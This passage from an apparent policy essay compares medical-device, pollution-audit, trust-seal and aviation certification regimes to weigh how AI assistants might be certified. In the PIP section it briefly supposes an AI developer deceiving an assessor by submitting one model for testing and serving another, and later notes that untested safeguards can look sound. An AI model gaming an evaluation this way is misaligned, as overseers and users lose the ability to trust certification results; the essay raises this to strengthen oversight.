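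### Was the extra evidence worth the wait?

Recalls are rare, and Grennan and Town argue that recall rates don't capture the main difference between the two systems, which is how precisely anyone knows how well a device works. Two stents can both be safe enough to stay on sale but lead to different numbers of heart attacks and repeat procedures. In the trials behind one FDA approval, for example, major cardiac events were 20% less common with Medtronic's Endeavor stent than with a Johnson & Johnson rival.

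European patients had more choice. In an average month, 49% of the stents that European hospitals used were not available in the US at the time, and 23% never became available there. Stents that did reach the US arrived an average of ten months later than in Europe, or 17 months later for the more advanced kind that releases a drug.

To find out whether the extra American testing was useful, Grennan and Town looked at sales within Europe, where some of the stents on sale were also in trials for the FDA and others weren't. If doctors learned from the trials, use of the stents being tested should have become less volatile as results came in. In monthly data from 416 European hospitals, it did, and it also rose on average. Use of the other stents showed neither pattern.

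This comparison would be misleading if manufacturers had sent the FDA only the stents that doctors were most unsure about. The stents in American trials looked better on average from the start, but doctors seemed about as uncertain about them as about the others.

Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to weigh better information against delay, cost and lost choice. They estimated that longer trials before approval could raise the total benefit from stents in the EU by 3% to 7%, and that the best trials would be at least 16 to 17 months longer than the EU required. They could not statistically distinguish the American policy from the best one in their model. Europe also benefited from tests that American law required, and the benefit to Europe would have fallen by 6.4% if the FDA had asked for no more than the EU did.

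European doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use of stents, because no one systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and what happened afterwards. If surveillance after approval could be as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, the gain would be 15% to 18%, although Grennan and Town call this an extreme case. Widespread use therefore tests the safety of stents or general-purpose AI assistants only if someone connects the use to the outcome.

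This is the best evidence available on the trade-off, but it covers only one type of device and a group of specialists who follow new trials closely. The model leaves out any effect of stricter rules on early-stage invention. It also can't measure the value of basic safety checks, because both systems had them. Doctors did not always wait for evidence, either. Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors essentially don't use devices approved before a clinical trial, but stents that never entered the US were popular even though few of them had a published trial.

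### PIP and the invented hip

The most notorious failure of European assessment involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP told its notified body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, that it used medical-grade silicone gel, but for most of the 2000s it filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors found the unapproved gel in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures, and the authorities took the implants off the market. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had them.

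TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's design documents and quality system. The EU's Court of Justice later considered whether TÜV Rheinland had owed patients more than this. According to the court, the assessor visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records, which could have shown whether the firm was buying enough of the approved gel.

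The FDA might not have caught this fraud from an application either, since PIP's documents described an acceptable product. American women avoided PIP's silicone implants partly because the FDA severely restricted all silicone implants between 1992 and 2006. But FDA inspectors visited PIP's factory in 2000 because of its saltwater implants, and the agency sent the firm a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults, while TÜV Rheinland's certificate remained in force for another ten years.

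PIP's deception worked because its assessor gave notice of its visits and examined documents. The assessor's private status doesn't explain the failure very well, since UL is also private but its inspectors visit factories unannounced and take samples off the production line. An AI developer could deceive an assessor in a similar way by submitting one model for testing and serving another, and an examiner who looked only at the paperwork would have little chance of noticing.

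*Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) reported that in a US congressional debate, one side had called the European system slick and efficient, while the other side had called it opaque and patchy. In October 2012 the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph published an undercover investigation in which reporters posed as the makers of an invented artificial hip. Its design resembled a metal-on-metal hip already recalled by its manufacturer, yet the reporters found notified bodies willing to help it towards a certificate.

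The investigation is good evidence that a manufacturer who shopped around could find a lenient assessor. It doesn't show how many assessors were lenient, and because the hip did not exist, no assessor took it through the whole process. Still, under the 1993 directive a manufacturer needed only one lenient assessor, since a certificate from any one of them allowed the device to be sold throughout the EU.

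### FDA's own failures

The real hip, DePuy's metal-on-metal ASR, had also got past FDA. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, sold ASR hips in both Europe and the United States. FDA cleared the American version in 2005 through the 510(k) route, without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled the hips worldwide in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

Devices approved through supplements have also had serious faults. In 2004 FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, as a modification of earlier models and without a trial in patients. Medtronic stopped selling it in 2007 because the wires could fracture, after surgeons had implanted about 268,000 of them.

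FDA often grants even full premarket approval on weaker evidence than the stent trials suggest. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* examined the main trials supporting 156 new high-risk heart devices that FDA approved between 2005 and 2020. Only 36% of the trials were randomised. Randomisation is impractical for some devices, but *From Registry to Reality* also notes that trials often relied on surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that stand in for how patients fare.

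FDA has sometimes been slower than Europe to deal with a device already on sale. It approved Essure, a metal coil for permanent contraception, in 2002. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023) found 4,994 eligible reports about it in FDA's database from the first ten months of 2018. Such reports don't prove that the device caused the harm, and lawsuits can prompt many at once. FDA required a new study and a prominent warning in 2016, but the device stayed on the American market until the end of 2018. An Irish notified body had suspended Essure's certificate in August 2017 while considering its renewal, and the manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the device from the European market soon afterwards.

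FDA's power to order recalls has also been less useful than it appears. In 2011 GAO found that in many of the highest-risk recalls, manufacturers could not correct or remove every device, often because they couldn't locate the devices or their users. FDA had no clear criteria for judging whether a recall had worked, and it did not routinely analyse its recall data to find wider problems.

A decade later, in June 2021, Philips began recalling millions of breathing machines because the foam inside them could break down and be inhaled. Nine months into the recall, in March 2022, FDA concluded that many users still didn't know about it and ordered Philips to do more to notify them.

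FDA has also kept some safety data from the public. For about twenty years it let certain manufacturers report some known problems in summaries that did not appear in its public database. It ended the programme in 2019, after journalists drew attention to it, and released the old reports. American patients could still find out much more than Europeans about the evidence behind a device, but FDA's public database was less complete than it appeared.

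### Lobbying over a European FDA

After the PIP scandal, some European politicians wanted to take the final decision on the riskiest devices away from notified bodies. In 2013 Dagmar Roth-Behrendt, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the new device law, proposed that an EU agency approve these devices instead. Medical groups such as the European Society of Cardiology also supported a more centralised system.

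Eucomed, then the manufacturers' European association, campaigned against central approval, arguing that it would delay new devices by years without making them safer. The Boston Consulting Group's comparison suited that argument. Parliament settled for stricter notified bodies and an additional expert review of some devices, and the final regulation took broadly the same approach.

Lobbying was probably not the only reason the industry got what it wanted on the question it cared about most. National governments would have had to give up some control and help pay for a larger agency. The EU had also designed the 1993 system to avoid slow, duplicated government approvals, after a frustrating attempt to harmonise its rules on food and drugs. In the US, Congress gave the FDA its device powers in 1976 after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women. Grennan and Town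 think these different histories largely explain why the two systems diverged.

American manufacturers used the comparison in the opposite direction, citing earlier European approvals as evidence that the FDA was too slow. Both campaigns treated delay as the main drawback of strict approval. Strict approval does cause delay, but Grennan and Town's results suggest that for stents the benefits outweighed it.

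### What the 2017 regulation changed

The 2017 regulation kept private assessment but was meant to fix several weaknesses that PIP and the invented hip had exposed. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority in examining a notified body before it can start work. Notified bodies must make regular announced visits to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices, and at least one unannounced visit every five years. These rules are stricter than TÜV Rheinland's practice at PIP, but UL inspects far more often.

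The regulation also requires more evidence. Makers of implants and other devices in the highest class must normally run a clinical investigation. A firm that wants to rely instead on similarity to a competitor's implant now needs a contract giving it continuing access to that competitor's technical documents. This makes the European version of substantial equivalence much harder to use than the American one. Makers of these devices must also write a summary of safety and clinical performance for the public.

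Existing notified bodies had to qualify again under the new rules, and many were slow to do so or dropped out. Only about twenty had qualified when the regulation took effect in May 2021. Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, describes the result as a shortage of assessors, long and unpredictable waits, high costs and rules that countries interpret differently. Gemmell works for InnoScot Health, which helps health workers in Scotland develop new products, so she sees the system from the applicant's side. But the EU also accepted that there was a problem, and in 2023 it extended the deadlines for moving older devices to the new rules to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

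Because of these extensions, some devices on sale in 2026 still rely on certificates from the old system, so it's too early to tell whether the regulation has made European patients safer. Hwang's results don't show this either, because the devices he studied all date from 2005 to 2010.

The shortage of assessors weakens one of the oldest objections to notified bodies, that manufacturers can pressure them by threatening to go to a competitor. That threat has little effect if every assessor has a waiting list. But good devices wait along with bad ones, and a small manufacturer may give up before its turn comes. A new certification scheme for AI could face the same problem if a law made certificates compulsory before there were enough competent examiners.

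### The reform in 2026

The European Commission proposed a major revision on 16 December 2025. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the main elements are lower risk classes for certain devices, a special route for breakthrough products, more predictable timetables for notified bodies and an end to fixed five-year recertification. The European Parliament's public health committee has since made some changes but kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

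National governments were more cautious about recertification. On 8 December 2026 their health ministers agreed on a joint position that keeps it for high-risk devices. Germany, France and Denmark had wanted to abolish it entirely, which they estimated would save about €227 million a year, according to *MDR-Reform* by the industry association Pharma Deutschland. The association criticised the ministers for keeping the requirement.

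TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the ministers' position would leave safety gaps by reducing independent checks and lowering safety requirements for AI. The testing companies earn money from those checks. TÜV-Verband suggested that manufacturers with a proven record of quality should get fewer checks and pay less, instead of a general reduction.

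Both groups have money at stake, but their dispute matters. For a good implant, renewal is costly and only confirms that the device is still good. But it also obliges someone outside the company to review the accumulated evidence on a fixed date, as the Irish notified body was doing when it suspended Essure. Dropping renewal would make more sense if Europe's surveillance were good enough to find failing devices between renewals. Parliament and the ministers still have to agree on a final text, so the five-year limit remains in force.

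## Who is more easily captured, a paid certifier or an agency?

A single client can capture a certifier more easily than an agency, because the client chooses and pays the certifier. A firm that needs an agency's approval can't get it elsewhere, so the firm alone has less power over the agency. But politicians, or an industry acting together, can put pressure on an agency. The evidence on paid certifiers is stronger than the evidence on agencies and includes a randomised experiment, but nobody has randomly assigned products to a certifier or an agency to see which is more lenient.

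An overseer is captured when its judgement bends towards the interests of the firms it oversees. This can happen without bribery or conscious dishonesty. The overseer may depend on the firms' fees. Its staff may come from the industry, hope to work there later or gradually adopt its outlook. Firms may also influence the standard they are judged against.

### What a harsh report costs a certifier

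Suppose an AI developer pays a certifier $500,000 a year under an arrangement with four years left. The certifier finds a serious fault and must decide whether to report it.

| | Harsh report | Lenient report |
|---|---|---|
| What might go wrong | The developer leaves | Someone exposes the fault |
| Chance | 50% | 5% |
| Cost if it happens | $2 million in fees | $10 million in lost business and claims |
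| Expected cost | $1 million | $500,000 |

The lenient report's expected cost to the certifier is $500,000 lower, even though exposure would cost five times as much as losing the client. The honest report has the lower expected cost only if the chance of exposure rises above 10% or the cost of exposure rises above $20 million. These figures leave out new clients that a lenient certifier might attract.

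Two changes would remove the $1 million. If an outside body assigns certifiers to developers at random, a developer can't replace a certifier that finds faults. If the certifier's fee comes from a common pool at a fixed rate, it earns the same whatever it reports. A lenient report would then gain the certifier nothing and still carry an expected cost of $500,000.

A certifier on a fixed fee could still save money by skipping tests, so someone else also has to repeat some of them. If these repeat tests raised the chance of exposing a lenient certifier from 5% to 20%, its expected cost of leniency would be $2 million.

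### The Gujarat experiment

Factories in Gujarat, India, that could cause serious pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who took readings in three seasons and reported them to the state regulator. As safeguards, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings.

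Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new system. The other plants hired auditors as before.

In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

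The colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as exceeding the legal limit for particulates, but 59% exceeded it when rechecked. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

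The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, but suspiciously many readings still fell just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the researchers' own research network. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Honest audits probably worked partly because the regulator was willing to act on them.

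Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses were introduced, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised when the bonuses began. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some rechecks.

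Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now chooses the auditor and the plant pays a fixed fee. A firm can therefore pay for its own examination without controlling the examiner, as long as it can't choose the examiner or negotiate the fee.

The same approach could work for the parts of an AI assistant's examination that have clear right answers, such as questions about drug interactions. A second laboratory could repeat those parts on the same version of the assistant, as the colleges repeated pollution readings.

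Random assignment also needs enough competent examiners. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use. But if only three laboratories could examine the most capable AI models, a developer could offer other work to all three, and so influence whichever one was assigned. Gujarat's auditors sold consulting services to plants, and the average consulting payment was larger than the average audit fee.

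### When the customer wants a pass

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price of a test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. It found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this implies that, for each additional rival nearby, roughly one in a hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

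Garages had a good reason to be lenient. A test cost $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, while a regular customer could spend thousands of dollars a year on servicing and repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

Bennett and colleagues couldn't place garages at random, but several of their comparisons suggest that competition caused the leniency. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. Competition had a larger effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Newly opened garages, which had few regular customers, responded most strongly to competition.

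In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of these garages, with at least one at each, and revoked 66 licences. This evidently didn't remove the incentive to pass cars that should fail.

Competition does not always encourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved went on to perform worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only when they faced competition. These findings are compatible with Bennett's because the effect of competition depends on whether the customer suffers from the misconduct. Diners will avoid a restaurant that poisons them, but a driver benefits from a false pass on an emissions test while other people breathe the exhaust. A developer that pays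 a certifier is in the driver's position, because it can benefit from a false pass while other people bear the harm.

Research on credit ratings suggests the same problem. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Becker and Milbourn (2011), discussed by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market. According to Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

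In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) built a model in which borrowers can shop for the best rating. In their model, a single agency can serve society better than two competing ones, and agencies inflate ratings more when many investors trust them without checking. Most people who see a seal on an AI assistant would probably trust it without checking.

### Trust seals

TRUSTe, a private company, sold seals that websites could display to show that they followed its privacy rules. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software looked for spam, spyware and similar problems. He found that 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

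In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. Someone who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less if it had the seal. The seal was probably worth most to sites that had trouble looking respectable without it, and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out.

TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves, and it charged up to $7,999 a year. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

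TRUSTe disputed Edelman's findings in 2006, after he had circulated an early version. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first (TRUSTe, 2006). Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a certifier can reject some applicants and still accept too many bad ones.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's privacy rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could comply with them and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the seal's narrow scope rather than favouritism towards clients, though few visitors would have known what the seal didn't cover. Edelman also had a possible conflict of interest, because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

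A rival seal from BBBOnLine did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy, although these numbers are too small to be sure that the seal did any good. BBBOnLine also charged its members, but it examined applicants in more detail, which made it slow. It later closed the privacy seal to new applicants. Certifiers paid by their clients therefore aren't always lenient, but a careful one may struggle to attract enough business.

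### Fees, deadlines and politicians

Agencies also take money from the firms they oversee. Drug makers have paid fees to FDA since 1992, and device makers since 2002. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of FDA's human drugs programme. But a firm pays the application fee whether FDA approves or rejects its product, and it can't take the application to a rival agency. In the earlier calculation, FDA's expected loss from a harsh decision would be close to zero.

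FDA depends on fees from the drug industry as a whole. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal FDA negotiates its performance goals, including deadlines for decisions, with the industry. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the pattern remained after the researchers corrected it. Rushed review isn't the same as capture, although the industry helped set the deadlines.

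Faster reviews also helped patients. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee system saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 56,000. The fees may have been worthwhile overall even if they made some decisions worse.

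Politicians can also pressure an agency over a single product. FDA reviewers had repeatedly objected to Menaflex, a knee implant made by ReGen Biologics of New Jersey, before the agency cleared it in December 2008. Four members of Congress from New Jersey had contacted FDA on the company's behalf. In a 2009 review of its own conduct, FDA acknowledged the pressure and its failure to follow normal procedures. It later withdrew the clearance, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had used the wrong legal process to do so.

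The case shows that a small company with political help can sometimes influence an agency. It also left a public record of letters, an internal inquiry and a court judgment. A certifier that gives in to a client usually leaves much less evidence for outsiders to find.

### Staff and outlook

An examiner can favour a client without thinking about the next fee. Cynthia Giles, who led enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the law professor Cary Coglianese describe laboratory experiments on this bias in *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, published by the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. People who merely imagined working for the seller in a made-up transaction became biased towards the seller. In another experiment, financial auditors became more biased when they had to explain their reasoning to a panel.

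Giles and Coglianese also examined 95 offset projects that had claimed far too many credits, according to the offset registry Verra or to published research. The climate news outlet Drilled reported that 21 of the 33 auditors on Verra's approved list had worked on at least one of these projects, so the problem extended beyond one or two bad firms. But the researchers chose projects already known to be faulty, so the figures don't show how often auditors make mistakes. A busy auditor could be among the 21 after one error in hundreds of audits. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* rejects the criticism and accuses the researchers of misunderstanding how third-party auditing works.

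Agency staff may also be influenced by the prospect of a job in the industry they oversee (the "revolving door"). *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) found that 15 of 26 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who had left the FDA later worked or consulted for the drug industry. The move is therefore common, but these figures don't show whether the reviewers had been lenient.

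Studies of officials' decisions have reached different conclusions about whether the prospect of an industry job makes them lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms defending its targets had generally been tougher in earlier cases. Lawyers may want to show future employers how formidable they are, while patent examiners gain little by refusing a potential employer's application.

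Private overseers have a revolving door too. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies shortly before going to work for them. The revolving door is therefore a reason to limit job moves in both systems, but little reason to prefer one to the other. It may matter a great deal for AI, because developers employ many of the people who understand the most capable models and can pay far more than a government.

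### The FAA and Boeing

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the work. Since 2009, Boeing has had a unit of employees authorised to make certification decisions on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid these employees and managed the unit. It had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

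Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without giving the FAA's certification engineers a revised safety assessment.

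*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a US House committee's investigation report, describes a 2016 Boeing survey of authorised employees. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such an employee may have more to lose than an outside certifier, because a harsh decision could affect their whole career and not just one contract.

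The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. These cases are better evidence of capture than the MCAS failure, which came partly from deception. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software. Even a strict agency can approve a dangerous product if the manufacturer controls the information the agency receives.

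Congress tightened the FAA's delegation system in December 2020. Supervisors who interfere with authorised employees now face penalties, and the FAA must check certain assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on new critical features. Delegation continues because the agency doesn't have the staff to examine every part of every aircraft.

A new AI agency could end up in a similar position. If it had a few dozen examiners and developers had thousands of specialists, it might ask the developers to test their own models and spend its time reading their reports. The agency would have a regulator's legal powers, but people paid by the developers would make many of the judgements.

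### Who influences the rules for AI?

AI companies can also influence the rules before anyone examines a product. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make a regulator prone to capture: rapid technical change, firms that know more than officials, and resources concentrated in a few companies. AI has all three. Officials who need technical advice often have to ask the companies they may regulate.

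Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen mentioned companies' influence over which issues reach the political agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned companies' influence on academic research. The interviews help identify methods of influence, but they can't show how often those methods changed a rule.

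Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for one method of capture, in which firms overwhelm officials with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the evidence each comment cited. Relative to the length of their comments, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law.

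As Tran and colleagues conclude, this is evidence against capture through public comments alone, but companies have other ways to reach officials. The study measured what commenters sent, not how officials used it or what companies told officials in private meetings. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final US rules in general. They also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

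Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* (2023) that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The final AI Act did not treat them that way. But other technology companies had made similar arguments, and there were reasonable grounds for regulating systems by their use, so the outcome alone does not show that OpenAI captured the lawmakers.

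*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI because of the risk of capture. Besides AI companies, it names other groups that might try to influence such a regulator, including lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, whose incomes AI could threaten. The concern applies to AI advice because a profession could persuade an agency to ban cheap, accurate advice to protect its own fees, and users would struggle to tell the ban from a safety rule.

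Moving oversight to private bodies wouldn't remove AI companies' influence. The companies would have seats on standards committees, as makers of gas heaters did, and would choose and pay the examiners unless the law prevented it. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, consider objections and defend the result in court, whereas UL did none of this for its desk standards for stoves.

### Would buyers find out?

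Defenders of private certification often reply that a certifier has only its reputation to sell. In the earlier calculation, a certifier with a more valuable reputation might lose $40 million if exposed, instead of $10 million. Leniency would then have an expected cost of $2 million, and honesty would be more profitable. The argument is sound if someone is reasonably likely to discover a bad certificate.

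Some of Gujarat's auditors did benefit from a good reputation. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 auditors working under the old system. Most underreported pollution, but a few were accurate and still found clients. Plants that hired a more accurate auditor received fewer costly penalties, even when the researchers accounted for the plants' earlier pollution. Accurate auditors also seemed to earn more, though the sample was too small to be sure.

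These auditors' reputations mattered because the regulator paid attention to them. It dealt with the same auditors every year, did its own inspections and, according to its head, knew which auditors were good. Cleaner plants could hire a respected auditor to show the regulator that they had little to hide. Even so, reputation had not stopped most of the false reports.

Visitors to websites were in a much weaker position. Edelman suggests that if users learn slowly, the good sites that join a scheme first give the seal a reputation that worse sites can later profit from. TRUSTe's membership fits this. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. Users also couldn't see whether TRUSTe carried out the annual checks it had promised. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it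 of skipping more than 1,000 of them between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled the case.

Exposure can destroy a certifier, as it did the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron was found to have published false accounts. But that risk had not stopped Andersen from approving the accounts for years. The partners who handled Enron also had more to gain from keeping the client than most of their colleagues, who shared the loss.

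Users of an AI assistant would probably learn even more slowly than visitors to websites. Suppose that a properly certified assistant gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 answers about medicines, and one with an undeserved certificate in two. Someone who asks 50 such questions in a year has about a 0.5% chance of getting a dangerous answer from the first and a 1% chance from the second, a difference almost nobody could detect from experience.

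A hospital group or health insurer could more easily tell the two assistants apart. In a million answers, it would expect about 100 dangerous ones from the better assistant and 200 from the worse one, and it could detect that difference by checking the answers or linking them to medical records. It could then refuse to accept the certifier's mark. Reputation is therefore more likely to discipline certifiers when large buyers use their certificates and check the results.

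A certifier's concern for its reputation would be much less effective against catastrophic misuse. An assistant might spend years refusing every request for help with a weapon because nobody capable had seriously tried to get past its safeguards. Buyers would see the same clean record whether the certifier had tested those safeguards well or badly.

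## What do today's AI certificates and audits examine?

The main AI certificates cover products built for a narrow task, a company's management, or the AI agents that businesses sell to each other. None shows how often a general assistant gives good advice. Outside evaluators have also examined Anthropic, which makes Claude, but they assessed catastrophic risks rather than everyday mistakes.

| Certificate | What the examiner looks at | Examiner | How long it lasts |
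|---|---|---|---|
| UL 3115 | A product that uses AI, judged for its intended use | UL Solutions | No term given when UL Solutions announced the first certificates |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI work | An independent certification body | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the company's controls over it | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and an outside auditor | One year, with new tests at least every quarter |

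### UL's mark for AI products

UL Solutions published UL 3115 on 31 October 2025. It is an "outline of investigation", a set of criteria UL Solutions writes for new technologies that don't yet have a UL standard. A product that meets the criteria can earn the UL mark before a full standard exists, as with the desk standard for woodstoves.

UL Solutions (2025) says its examiners consider robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias. Most of these are much harder to measure than a physical property such as temperature. According to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, the examiners check whether the maker has put suitable safety measures in place, given the product's intended use and level of risk. They look at how the maker collects data, keeps records and manages the product over its life, and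 at how people oversee and control it. UL 3115 can be used alongside older product standards, so an AI-controlled heater could still go through the usual tests for fire and shock. The maker remains responsible for how the product is designed and run.

UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two UL 3115 certificates on 12 March 2026. One went to Qcells for an AI agent that helps manage energy in data centres. The agent forecasts power generation, demand and grid conditions, coordinates on-site equipment and advises the human operators. The other went to Omniconn Platform 4.0, which brings a building's sensors and controls into one system to monitor them, predict problems and adjust things like cooling. UL Solutions does not appear to have announced any more certificates by early December 2026.

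Both products are much easier to examine than a general assistant. If the Qcells agent forecasts that a data centre will need 40 megawatts and the centre uses 50, the operator can measure the error. Someone might ask a general assistant about a drug dose and then about a will, and its maker has not specified a single use for UL to judge it against.

UL Solutions said the certificates confirmed "trustworthy performance in mission-critical environments". This is a stronger claim than saying that suitable safety measures are in place, and the announcement included no test results or pass marks to support it. It also didn't specify a version of the Qcells product, so an outsider can't tell which future update the certificate wouldn't cover.

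The UL that Cheit studied in the 1980s was a non-profit, but UL Solutions is a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Besides AI certificates, it sells advice on using AI responsibly and a separate service that checks marketing claims about AI products. In its medical device business, UL Solutions won't consult for manufacturers whose products it assesses as a notified body, because of the conflict of interest. It announced no similar restriction when it launched its AI services, although a certifier paid to help design a product's safeguards has a reason to find them adequate.

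### Certifying the company

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, covers a company's procedures, not its assistant's answers. Two companies could both hold one even if one's assistant missed 2% of dangerous drug combinations and the other's missed 20%. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier does a smaller audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, so users of general assistants may well come across it.

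Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten ways of overseeing AI, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 as strong on independent assurance and on covering a system's whole life, but gave it the lowest rating for showing real-world impact and for giving buyers a usable signal. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on published documents. ISO/IEC 42001 was never meant to compare products, so the low ratings aren't really a criticism of it.

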